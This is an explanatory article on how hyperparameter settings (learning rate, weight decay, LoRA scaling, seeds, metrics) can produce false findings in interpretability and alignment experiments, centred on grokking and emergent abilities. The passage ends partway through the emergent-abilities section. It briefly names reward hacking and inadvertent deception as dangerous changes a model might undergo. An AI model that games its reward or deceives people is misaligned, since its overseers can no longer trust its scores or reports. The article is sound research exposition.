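# Hyperparameter artifacts mistaken for findings in interpretability and alignment experiments

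## What is a hyperparameter artifact?

A hyperparameter is a setting that an experimenter fixes before training or analyzing a neural network, unlike a weight, which is a number that training adjusts. Examples include the size of each training step and the strength of any pressure toward simpler solutions. A hyperparameter artifact is a result that comes from one of these settings but that researchers attribute to something else, such as the training data or the network's design.

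Anyone who trains networks can run into this problem. It has particular consequences in interpretability research, which studies how a trained network computes its outputs, and in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Findings in these fields often serve as warnings about what models may do, or as reassurance that a safety method works. A developer who acts on a warning that holds at only one step size may spend months on the wrong problem. It is just as easy to repeat a sound experiment with a badly chosen step size, fail to find the effect, and dismiss a real danger.

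### What happens in a training run

A network turns an input into an output by arithmetic on its weights. Write θ for the whole list of weights. The loss, L(θ), is a single number for how badly the network's outputs fit the training examples. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates the gradient ∇L(θ), which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the other way:

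θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Suppose a model has only one weight, θ, and the loss is 5θ², so the best value is zero and the gradient is 10θ. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1 − 10η. At η = 0.01, the weight shrinks by a tenth per step and is close to zero within fifty steps. At η = 0.0001, it still has more than a third of its starting value after a thousand steps. At η = 0.3, it changes sign and doubles in size at every step, so training diverges. The task and the data are the same in all three runs. In real networks, two learning rates may both reduce the loss yet produce networks that behave differently.

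Most experimenters add some regularization, meaning any pressure toward simpler or smaller solutions. Weight decay, with strength λ, is a common form. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

θ_new = (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L(θ)

*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) gives the shrinking factor in this form, following the software library PyTorch, and points out that the decay enters the update only through the product ηλ. An experimenter who reports changing only the learning rate has therefore also changed the pace of the decay. According to *Straight to Zero* (2025), language-model training typically uses λ = 0.1, and 1/(ηλ) gives a rough time scale, in steps, over which the weights average their past updates. With η = 0.001, that is 10,000 steps. Cutting the learning rate to 0.0001 raises it to 100,000 steps, possibly longer than the whole run.

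The name "weight decay" can also mislead because it refers to more than one procedure. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) starts from an older formula with the factor 1 − λ, where λ = 0.1 would remove a tenth of every weight at every step. The paper also shows that shrinking the weights directly is not always the same as adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. The two are equivalent under the plain gradient step, once λ is rescaled by the learning rate. They differ under Adam, a popular training method that adjusts the step for each weight according to the past size of its gradients, because Adam rescales the penalty too, so weights with large gradients are penalized less. Software libraries have used the same name for both, so two laboratories can report the same λ after running different procedures.

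The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Researchers commonly train with several seeds and average the results. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that this is a theoretical choice, because it treats differences between seeds as noise rather than as something to explain. They argue that without systematic studies of this variation, nobody can tell a fundamental phenomenon from an implementation detail.

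Many of the experiments in alignment research start from a model that someone else has already trained, and continue with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. A cheaper method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W0 and learns a small addition to it:

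W = W0 + (α/r)BA

W0 is a d × k matrix, B is d × r, and A is r × k. The rank, r, sets how many independent directions the addition can use. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model.

The factor α/r is a hyperparameter that affects training. Hu and colleagues say that tuning α under Adam is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate, if one scales the initial weights to match. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style guide, explains that without the division by r, doubling the rank would roughly double the size of the addition. An experimenter who fixes α at 16 and raises the rank from 8 to 32 lowers the factor from 2 to 0.5, which keeps the total change about level. (The guide adds that above rank 64 or so, dividing by the square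 root of r is more stable.) But the guide also lists α = 2r as common practice, which keeps the factor at 2 for every rank, so by the guide's own reasoning the size of the change grows with the rank. Two people who both say that they varied the rank may therefore have run different experiments. If α was raised along with the rank, an effect that appears at high rank could come mainly from the larger change rather than the extra directions.

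After training, researchers need a metric, which is a rule that turns the model's outputs into a score. The score might be the share of answers that are exactly right, or the share that a second model rates as harmful. Metrics have settings too, such as the rating at which an answer counts as harmful. To learn how much any of these choices matters, researchers run a sweep, which means they repeat the experiment with different values of one or more hyperparameters. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a guide to tuning, calls each run a trial and the range of permitted values the search space.

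### When a result counts as an artifact

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an "artifact" in experimental science is a result that does not manifest the natural phenomenon under study. That definition is hard to apply to neural networks, which have no natural state because someone chose every setting. Dependence on a setting is not enough to make a result an artifact either, because every result depends on settings, if only because no network learns anything at a learning rate of zero.

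A better starting point from the philosophy of psychology is Feest (2022), *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter*, which treats an experimental result as the conclusion of an inference from data, roughly of the form "phenomenon A has feature B in population C under circumstances D". An artifact is the conclusion of such an inference when it is unsound because the researchers wrongly believe that their data bear on the claim. The measurements may still be accurate. WashU's *One researcher’s artifact is another’s result* describes a compatible view held by two of the university's scholars, the philosopher Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen. They hold that an artifact requires a fault in the causal chain between the object and the observation, and that what counts as a fault depends on what the researcher wants to know.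 For example, kidney stones make an ultrasound image sparkle. An anatomist would call the sparkles artifacts because there are none in the kidney, but a doctor looking for stones would treat them as evidence.

For training experiments, "circumstances D" includes the hyperparameters. Anyone who makes a claim about networks also states or implies a range of settings where it should hold. The result is an artifact if the proposed explanation fails within that range, and a conditional finding if the effect and its explanation are real but hold only within limits.

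Take an invented case. A team trains networks on a puzzle with strong weight decay, finds that they learn the general rule instead of memorizing the examples, and writes that this type of network favors general rules. A second team trains the same type with weak decay, and the networks memorize. It then trains a quite different type with strong decay, and those networks learn the rule. The first team's explanation has failed at settings that any reader would have taken it to cover, so its result is an artifact. Had the team written that strong weight decay leads these networks to the general rule, the very same runs would have supported a conditional finding. (Weight decay plays a similar part in the dispute over grokking, a network's sudden success on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples.)

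Authors seldom list the settings for which they would defend a claim, so the range is usually implied. A fair reading is probably the range that practitioners would ordinarily use for that kind of model, though people can disagree about what that includes. This reading rules out some weak refutations. For example, a critic shows very little by making an effect vanish with a learning rate at which the network fails to learn its task. However, Google warns that every hyperparameter an experimenter holds fixed adds a caveat to the conclusions, whether or not the experimenter writes it down.

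### Four kinds of claim

How much a hyperparameter setting can undermine a finding depends on what the researchers claim. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda ranks claims by strength, from existence proofs to guarantees, and asks for more evidence for stronger claims. For hyperparameters, it helps to separate claims of existence, prevalence, shape and comparison.

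An existence claim is a claim that something can happen. One configuration is enough to establish it if the result is trustworthy, even if the effect disappears at other learning rates or appears with only one seed in twenty. The psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial laboratory findings because they show what can occur, even if it rarely does. An existence claim is in doubt when researchers may have misidentified what happened. If a model they describe as deceptive merely failed to parse the question, or if a bug in the scoring code produced the number, the claimed effect did not occur. An unusual setting doesn't make the claim false, but it may make it less useful, because a developer who would never train that way has less reason to worry.

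"This usually happens" is a claim about prevalence, and a single configuration provides almost no evidence for it. Supporting it requires runs that represent a population of settings. Ten seeds at one learning rate show how much the seed matters at that learning rate, but give no information about other learning rates. Much confusion starts when a paper shows that an effect can occur, and its readers conclude, or its own abstract states, that it usually does.

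A claim of shape is a claim about how an effect changes with another quantity, for instance that it grows with model size. It can be wrong if the metric stretches or flattens the curve, or if a hyperparameter's best value changes with that quantity. Google gives the example of weight decay, whose best strength typically depends on model size, so we learn little by comparing different sizes at one fixed strength. If a setting suits small models but makes large ones train poorly, the effect can seem to shrink with size when only training quality has declined.

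A comparison claim is a claim that A beats B, whether or not A and B are methods. An experiment that compares a model fine-tuned on harmful text with one fine-tuned on harmless text also counts, and it fails if the settings are not fair to both models.

### How a setting produces a false finding

An artifact arises most directly when the setting itself creates the effect, as in the puzzle example. A setting can also create an effect by damaging the model. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on a peculiar dataset at a very high learning rate, and the model then gives strange answers to unrelated questions. They may report that the dataset taught the model a trait. But the large training steps may have broken the model, in which case an ordinary dataset at the same learning rate would have produced equally strange answers.

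A lucky random seed can also produce an artifact. Suppose an effect appears in one run out of ten, purely because of random choices. A team that tries ten seeds has about a 65 percent chance of seeing it at least once (one minus 0.9 to the tenth power). If the team reports only that run, readers will mistake a rare result for a typical one. This can happen without any dishonesty, because the team may have thought the earlier runs were failed attempts to get the experiment working.

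A metric can make a smooth trend look abrupt. If a long answer earns credit only when every part is right, a model can improve steadily for a long time while its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. The score does jump, but this doesn't show that the model's ability jumped.

Comparisons suffer most from a setting that both arms share, because sharing it looks like fairness. Suppose that researchers want to know which of two fine-tuning methods better teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Here are invented refusal rates, in percent, at six learning rates:

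| Learning rate | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 66 | 41 |
| 0.00003 | 74 | 52 |
| 0.0001 | 79 | 68 |
| 0.0003 | 72 | 81 |
| 0.001 | 55 | 86 |
| 0.003 | 31 | 77 |

The researchers know method A well and usually train at a learning rate of 0.0001. They run both methods at that rate and find that A wins, 79 to 68. But B reaches 86 at its own best learning rate, 0.001, while A's best is 79, so B wins by seven points when each method is tuned. One possible reason is that B multiplies its updates by a small factor, as LoRA does when α/r is small, and so needs a larger learning rate to move the model equally far. If the researchers had used B's best rate for both methods, they would have named the right winner but reported a lead of 31 points. It is still true that A beats B at a learning rate of 0.0001, but that finding is conditional on the learning rate and not very interesting.

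Google calls the learning rate in such a comparison a nuisance hyperparameter, because experimenters aren't studying it but must tune it separately for each arm to make the comparison fair. Tuning helps only if the search space is wide enough. A sweep that stopped at 0.0001 would have found B's best score at the edge of the range, which is a sign to search further, according to Google's guide. In *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) call it "hyperparameter deception" when one search range favors one algorithm and another range favors its rival.

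The choice of range also affects measures of fragility. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, measures sensitivity as the highest score in a sweep minus the lowest, divided by the average. Method A's sensitivity is 0.76 over all six learning rates, but 0.09 over the three from 0.00003 to 0.0003. A researcher could honestly describe the method as fragile or robust depending on the range, so the sensitivity figure means little without it.

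Finally, the tool researchers use to analyze a network can create the structure they report. A standard clustering program set to find ten groups will return ten groups, even from evenly scattered random points. Feest discusses a physical example from biology, the mesosome. For some years researchers believed they had discovered a new component of bacterial cells because they could see it under electron microscopes, but their method of preparing the samples had created it.

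## Is grokking a product of weight decay?

Power and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets*, trained small transformers on tasks such as addition modulo 97, where sums start again from zero at 97, so 90 + 10 gives 3. For this task, they trained each network on some of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The networks soon got every training pair right but did badly on the unseen pairs, the usual sign of memorization. After much longer training, sometimes hundreds of thousands of steps, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent. Power and colleagues named this grokking.

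Someone who tested such a network soon after it had fitted its training examples would have found that it couldn't do the task, though it could later in the same run. In this case the late change was an improvement, but a safety test done that early would also miss a harmful change. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) treated grokking as a small, manageable example of abrupt change in neural networks. Their example of a dangerous change was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They wanted to find quantities that move gradually before such a change and so give warning of it.

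Weight decay soon became a leading explanation for grokking. Many grokking experiments use it at λ = 1, ten times the typical value for language models. If weight decay is what produces grokking, networks trained without it should never grok, and the warning about late changes in behavior applies only to people who use that setting.

### How weight decay could cause the delay

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. The training set was 30 percent of the 12,769 pairs, and every step used all of it. The network fitted the training pairs early, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100 percent only after about 10,000 steps.

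The explanation starts with two ways a network can fit the training pairs. It can store each answer separately, which takes more weight the more pairs there are, or compute the sum by a general method, which takes the same weight for any number of pairs. The network memorizes first because memorizing is easier to reach by small steps. By then the loss is close to zero and its gradient is weak, but weight decay still shrinks every weight at every step. This favors the general method, which gets the same answers from smaller weights, so the network gradually comes to rely on it. Once the general method can handle the training pairs alone, the loss no longer keeps the memorizing weights from shrinking, and decay removes them. Accuracy on unseen pairs then jumps, because those weights had been interfering with the answers.

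Nanda and colleagues could follow this process because they had worked out the general method their network learned, which uses trigonometry. At each stage of training, they removed that method's contribution from the outputs and measured the loss on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 steps, this loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was fitting its examples without the general method. From 1,400 to 9,400 steps, removing the method raised the training loss more and more, while the network's loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. Performance on unseen pairs jumped between 9,400 and 14,000 steps, as the total size of the weights fell sharply. The general method had therefore been developing for thousands of steps before performance on unseen pairs improved.

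### How long the delay lasts

A toy model with two weights shows where the delay comes from. Suppose the model computes θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and x₂ is zero in every training example. Training quickly finds a good value for θ₁. But θ₂ has no effect on the training predictions, so its gradient is always zero, and without weight decay it keeps its random starting value. That value causes errors on new examples where x₂ isn't zero. Weight decay shrinks it gradually, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each step, while the training loss stays flat.

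Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derived the waiting time for models whose output is linear in their weights, when training uses momentum. Momentum means that each step also includes a fraction β of the previous step. Let q be the leftover weight along a direction that makes no difference to the training predictions. It changes according to

q_next = (1 + β − ηλ)q − βq_previous

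If q shrinks by a small fraction s at each step, substituting that into the equation gives s ≈ ηλ/(1 − β) when decay is weak. The leftover therefore falls to about 37 percent of its size (a factor of e) in roughly

(1 − β)/(ηλ)

steps. The factor 1 − β appears because momentum repeats each pull toward zero in later steps, at strengths β, β² and so on. At β = 0.9 the original pull and its repetitions together come to ten times the original pull alone.

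This result applies when the decay enters as a penalty in the loss. If the training program shrinks the weights directly instead, momentum doesn't repeat the pull, and the time is 1/(ηλ), the same time scale that *Straight to Zero* gives for language models. At η = 0.001 and β = 0.9, the two versions compare as follows:

| Weight decay λ | Decay as a penalty in the loss | Decay applied directly to the weights |
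|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
| 0.1 | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
| 0.01 | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps |

Removing 99 percent of the leftover takes about 4.6 times as long, so the penalty version needs 460 steps at λ = 1 and 46,000 at λ = 0.01. An experimenter who stops after 20,000 steps would see the network generalize at λ = 1 but not at λ = 0.01. The formula is approximate. At λ = 1, Kim's exact expression gives about 89 steps rather than 100, before multiplying by 4.6.

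Kim proved these results for gradient descent with heavy-ball momentum, a squared-error loss, and steps that use the whole training set. They don't cover Adam or AdamW, the variant of Adam that shrinks weights directly. Many grokking experiments, including those of Nanda and colleagues, use AdamW, so the table can't be relied on to predict their step counts.

For real networks, the formula shows at best how the time scales with the hyperparameters. Kim tested it on a small nonlinear network learning addition modulo 17, with 27 combinations of learning rate, decay and momentum. Among the runs that reached 90 percent accuracy on unseen pairs, the time taken grew almost exactly in proportion to (1 − β)/(ηλ). In one run the formula gives about 1,700 steps, but the network fitted its training pairs after about 400 steps and passed 90 percent on unseen pairs after about 10,500. This is a single-seed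 result, and the network started with weights five times the standard size to make it memorize first. Kim also tracked the directions that, as measured early in training, should have accounted for the delay. The leftover in them shrank several times more slowly than the test loss. Kim takes this as a sign that the network was still learning new features, which the linear theory leaves out.

In the formula, the delay grows without limit as λ goes to zero, so a network without weight decay would never grok under this theory. Kim states, however, that grokking without weight decay is outside the theory's scope.

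### Settings that make grokking come and go

Nanda and colleagues switched weight decay off and found no grokking. Removing the general method's contribution did no damage at any stage, which suggests that the network never formed it. Weaker decay slowed grokking and stronger decay sped it up. (The paper's appendix lists epoch counts for three decay strengths, but their order contradicts its text and figure caption, so only the direction of the effect is reliable.) When they reduced the modulus to 53, the networks never generalized with a decay of 1, but they did with a decay of 5. They guess that memorizing so few pairs takes little weight, so stronger decay is needed to make the general method the better option.

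The amount of data mattered as much. The networks grokked when trained on 30 to 50 percent of the pairs. With 60 percent or more they generalized at once, and with 10 or 20 percent they hadn't generalized after 40,000 steps. The same team trained a network to add five-digit numbers, using new random examples at every step. It never had a fixed set to memorize, and its training and test losses fell together. When the researchers restricted the training data to 700 examples, the network grokked.

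The initial size of the weights also affects grokking. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2023) explains grokking by comparing how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. Networks with large weights can fit their training examples and still fail on new ones, because good test results require a size within a narrower range. A network that starts with very large weights fits its training examples at that size, and weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights into the range where the network generalizes. Enlarging the initial weights produced grokking on ordinary tasks where it normally doesn't occur, such as recognizing handwritten digits, so the delay in those experiments was a result of the unusual initialization.

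These dependencies can easily produce false conclusions about other things. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, compared network designs on addition modulo 97. Their abstract says that simple networks with four layers "consistently" fail to grok, while eight-layer networks with added stabilizing connections recover. The four-layer networks did fail in all five seeds, against one failure in five for two layers and two in five for eight. But the paper's own later experiment undermines the claim about depth. In it, Manir and Rupa trained four-layer networks with three activation functions (the simple nonlinear function that a network applies to each unit's value) in two configurations. Configuration A had a learning rate of 0.01, a weight decay of 0.002 and 256 units per layer. Configuration B had a learning rate of 0.03, a weight decay of 0.0005 and 512 units.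 The numbers of seeds that grokked were:

| Activation function | Configuration A | Configuration B |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| ReLU | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tanh | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The "failure" of four-layer networks is the GELU result in configuration A. Four-layer GELU networks succeeded every time in configuration B, so the claim about depth is an artifact of the settings. The failed networks hadn't fitted their training pairs, so their failure is weak evidence about delayed generalization. Manir and Rupa attribute the poor fit to excessive weight decay. The ranking of activation functions also reverses between the two columns, which resembles the "hyperparameter deception" that Cooper and colleagues described for comparisons of algorithms.

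It is hard to tell which of the three changes between A and B mattered most. The product ηλ is nearly the same in both (0.00002 and 0.000015), so Kim's time scale can't account for the difference. Weight decay evidently affects more than timing, since it also limits how large the weights can stay and therefore whether the network can fit its examples at all.

Manir and Rupa also found an artifact in their own earlier work. They had estimated that transformers take 2.18 times as long to grok as simple networks, but that transformer had a poorly chosen learning rate and weight decay. With better settings for each design, the delay averaged 50,800 steps for the transformer and 45,600 for the simple network, a ratio of 1.11. The transformer's delay varied so much between seeds that the remaining gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

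### What one run can show

Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, measured how often grokking happens across repeated runs. The model has only 11,856 parameters, which makes hundreds of runs practical. Ootani fine-tuned it on addition modulo 10, with 80 of the 100 possible pairs for training, and counted a run as a success if accuracy on the held-out pairs ever reached 70 percent.

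Without weight decay, 20 percent of seeds succeeded. The rate was 27 percent at a decay of 0.01, 90 percent at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. The paper describes this as a sweep with ten seeds at each value, but ten seeds can't give 27 percent. That figure matches a separate experiment in the paper at the same decay, where 81 of 300 seeds succeeded. With only ten seeds at zero decay, the difference between 20 and 27 percent could easily be chance. The rise to 90 percent and the drop to zero are far too large to be chance. Both also appeared when Ootani raised the success threshold to 80 percent accuracy, which changed the four rates to 20, 17, 70 and 0 percent.

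A weight decay of 1.0 prevented grokking in every run here, while the same value reliably produced it for Nanda and colleagues. The two experiments differ in learning rate, model and task, so a decay strength that works in one may not work in the other.

Ootani then changed the number of processor threads that share the arithmetic, which should not matter. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum can change its last digits. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different answers. Ootani trained 300 seeds with one thread and again with four, keeping the data, the starting weights and the order of examples the same. The outcome changed for 49 seeds, with 28 going from failure to success and 21 from success to failure, so the total number of successes changed only from 74 to 81. Moving from a processor to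 a graphics card changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds and the total from 86 to 85.

So rounding errors can decide whether a particular run of this model groks, but they have no detectable effect on how often it does. Ootani nearly concluded otherwise, because early runs suggested that changing the thread count cut the success rate from 95 to 55 percent and that using the graphics card cut it from 95 to 45 percent. Both effects disappeared when Ootani compared the same seeds under both conditions. A third mistaken explanation was that the model had hit a limit on a harder task, ab + cd modulo 10, where none of ten seeds succeeded. Ootani groups this with the other two as a confusion caused by seeds, but it was refuted by increasing the share of possible inputs used for training. The failed runs had used about 8 percent, and at 40 percent all five seeds succeeded.

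One limit of these numbers is that memorization came only slightly before generalization in Ootani's runs, so the runs lack the long delay that made grokking famous. Another is that rounding errors might average out in a larger network, which has many more weights, a question Ootani leaves open.

### Grokking without weight decay

Most of the evidence so far fits the view that weight decay is the main control on grokking, but one-fifth of Ootani's seeds succeeded without it, and Power and colleagues had already seen grokking without any regularization when the training set was large enough. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) noted this earlier result and asked why regularization becomes so important when the training set is small. They argue that, without it, the computer's arithmetic breaks down before the network can generalize.

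A network that chooses among several answers gives each one a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability. Once the network gets every training example right, multiplying all its logits by the same number above one always lowers this loss, because it raises the network's confidence without changing its answers. Prieto and colleagues found that, after this point, the gradient points largely in the direction that scales up the logits, which they call naïve loss minimization.

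The logits keep growing until they run into rounding error. With two possible answers, if the correct logit leads the other by g, the correct answer's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−g)). In the common 32-bit number format, once g passes about 17, the computer rounds 1 + e^(−g) to exactly 1. The loss becomes exactly zero and the correct answer's gradient vanishes, which Prieto and colleagues call softmax collapse. In the 64-bit format, this happens at a lead of about 37, so the extra precision only delays the problem.

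They tested this account by training networks without weight decay. On training sets of intermediate size, the networks began to generalize and then stopped, and the stop coincided with softmax collapse. With 64-bit arithmetic, the collapse came later and the networks generalized further. Setting the correct answers' gradients to zero stopped generalization in much the same way. The team also replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function called StableMax, which grows linearly for positive logits. Networks that had been stuck at chance level then grokked without weight decay. Their weights grew substantially as they grokked, which counts against any theory in which the weights must shrink before the network generalizes.

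A second change removed the delay. At each step, Prieto and colleagues subtracted the part of the gradient that points along the current weights, because that part mostly scales up the logits. With this method, a transformer learned subtraction modulo 113 and reached 100 percent accuracy on unseen pairs within 400 steps, without first going through a memorization phase. On this account, weight decay works by counteracting the growth of the weights, and it works late because shrinking the weights does not matter more than raising confidence until late in training.

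All these networks trained with λ = 0, so their grokking can't be a product of weight decay in particular. Both changes could still regularize training in other ways. StableMax alters the loss, so it may favor different solutions, and removing part of the gradient limits the growth of the weights. Regularization is a somewhat plausible explanation for the results of the second method, but much less so for the 64-bit experiment, where only the precision of the arithmetic changed.

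Softmax collapse probably explains why Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay. This isn't certain, because Prieto and colleagues used the same task but mainly trained on 40 percent of the pairs rather than 30. If softmax collapse is the explanation, Nanda and colleagues missed the effect because of the number of bits used in the loss calculation, a setting that hardly anyone thinks of as a choice.

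The choice of loss matters for the same reason. A squared-error loss rises when logits overshoot their targets, so training doesn't keep increasing them indefinitely. According to Prieto and colleagues, this explains why several groups had seen grokking without regularization in shallow networks trained with that loss. They also report that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize in the same setting, so the squared-error loss isn't sufficient on its own.

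Weight decay isn't the only form of regularization that produces grokking. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained networks on addition modulo 97 and observed grokking with two other penalties. The ℓ1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights and favors networks with many zero weights, while the nuclear norm favors low-rank weight matrices. The delay again grew as the learning rate times the penalty strength got smaller, and the paper proves a general version of that relation. With the ℓ1 penalty, the sum of squared weights, which weight decay reduces, went up even as the network generalized.

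This conflicts with the results of Nanda and colleagues, who tried ℓ1 penalties and never saw grokking. They suggested that the penalty pushes the network away from the general method. But they tried only strengths of 1, 10 and 100, and Notsawo and colleagues' theorem requires a small penalty, because a large one can stop the network from fitting its training examples. The architectures also differed, so strength may not be the whole reason for the conflict, but a sweep that started at 1 was a weak basis for ruling out ℓ1.

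Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, proved that grokking can occur with zero weight decay. Their model has to sort examples into two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. Each example contains one reliable but faint feature, equal to εy, and d features of pure noise, z. The model computes

f = uv(εy) + w·z

where u, v and the list w are weights. The noise features let it fit many of the training labels by coincidence, and it does this early. The reliable feature enters through the product uv, which grows at a rate proportional to its own size and to ε. It therefore starts slowly, and accuracy on new examples stays low until it has grown. With n training examples, and fewer noise features than examples, the waiting time scales as

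1/(2ε(1 − d/n))

For n = 400, d = 360 and ε = 0.01, that is 500 units of training time. Weight decay doesn't appear in the expression. The slow part is the growth of a weak signal, whereas in Kim's model it was the removal of a leftover.

Adding decay to this model can prevent grokking. At ε = 0.01, a decay of 0.001 suppresses the reliable feature so much that the model never reaches 95 percent accuracy on new examples. When the signal is ten times stronger, the same decay is too weak to have this effect. The theorem covers a very simple model and doesn't show that transformers learning arithmetic behave this way. But one proven counterexample is enough to refute the claim that weight decay is necessary for grokking in general.

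### Which claim survives?

Grokking does not require weight decay. The runs without decay that seemed to show otherwise may have been accurate, but they supported only a narrower claim about small training sets and a standard softmax loss in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Treating that result as a rule about how neural networks generalize mistakes an artifact of those settings for a general finding.

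There is good evidence that moderate weight decay makes grokking much more likely when a small network trains repeatedly on a limited set of examples with the standard loss. Within the range that works, a larger ηλ shortens the delay, and above that range decay stops the network from learning. Several teams have found this pattern with different networks and training methods. The range differs between experiments, so a report that some network "does not grok" means little unless the experimenters swept the decay strength and checked that the network fitted its training examples.

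Grokking interested safety researchers because it showed that a network's behavior can change long after its training results have leveled off. That finding never depended on weight decay, and it is stronger now because a developer can't rule out such a change by turning decay off. Experiments on modular arithmetic can't establish how often this happens in large language models. Nanda and colleagues found no delay in networks trained on a constant supply of new examples, and pretraining a language model, which uses mostly new text, resembles that case. Fine-tuning a model for many passes over a small dataset is closer to the conditions in which grokking occurs.

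## Are emergent abilities created by the choice of metric?

Grokking is a sudden improvement within one training run. Researchers have also reported sudden improvements from one model to a larger one. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do. On a graph of score against model size, the score stays close to random guessing up to some critical size and then climbs well above it. (Emergent misalignment, a later finding about fine-tuning, shares only the word.)

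Arithmetic was one example of a reported emergent ability. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Another example was performance on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

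Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, because those models showed no trend. They also described how GPT-3's developers guessed wrong about Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model failed the test, and its developers suspected that its design was at fault. Google's PaLM later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters, without the redesign that GPT-3's developers had suggested.

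Developers test small models partly to learn what larger ones will be able to do. Jumps like these would make those tests less reliable, as grokking does for tests done partway through training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that these tests offer limited assurance if a slight increase in size or training time can add a hazardous ability. Wei and colleagues listed inadvertent deception and harmful content among the risks that might appear only in future models.

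They had also considered whether the scoring was responsible for the jumps. They wrote that the score may hide steady progress if a long answer earns credit only when it is entirely right. They checked six of the emergent tasks and found that the models' loss on the correct answers improved even at model sizes where the score was flat. But they thought this was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks, where errors can't build up over a long answer.

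### How steady progress can look like a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this doubt into a general explanation. A language model writes its answer as a series of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits. Suppose the model gets each token right with probability p, the correct answer has L tokens, and errors on different tokens are independent. The chance that the whole answer is right, which is the expected exact-match score, is then

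p × p × ... × p = p^L

Token edit distance is a more lenient metric. It counts how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. If we ignore additions and deletions, each of the L tokens is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the average distance is

L(1 − p)

For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics give:

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Exact match (p^5) | Average edit distance, 5(1 − p) |
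|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

The average answer has one fewer wrong token in each successive row. Exact match rises by 14 points from the first row to the second, and by 42 points from the second to the third.

Schaeffer and colleagues connect p to model size through scaling laws, the observation that a language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. For a model with N parameters, they write the loss per token as (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative, and then p = e^(−loss). In an invented example, five models, each ten times larger than the last, have losses of 1.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Their exact-match scores on five tokens are 0.03, 1.8, 14, 37 and 61 percent, and their edit distances are 4.0, 2.8, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.5. Someone who tested only the two smallest models and the largest would report a leap from 2 to 61 percent.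 Large gaps in model size were common in practice. Schaeffer and colleagues could test only four GPT-3 models, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next.

Small test sets make the early part of the curve look even flatter. A model with 3 percent accuracy can sometimes do the task, but on a 20-question test it would score zero more than half the time (0.97^20, or 54 percent). A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one right answer requires 99 questions for this model and around 9,000 for the smallest model in the invented case.

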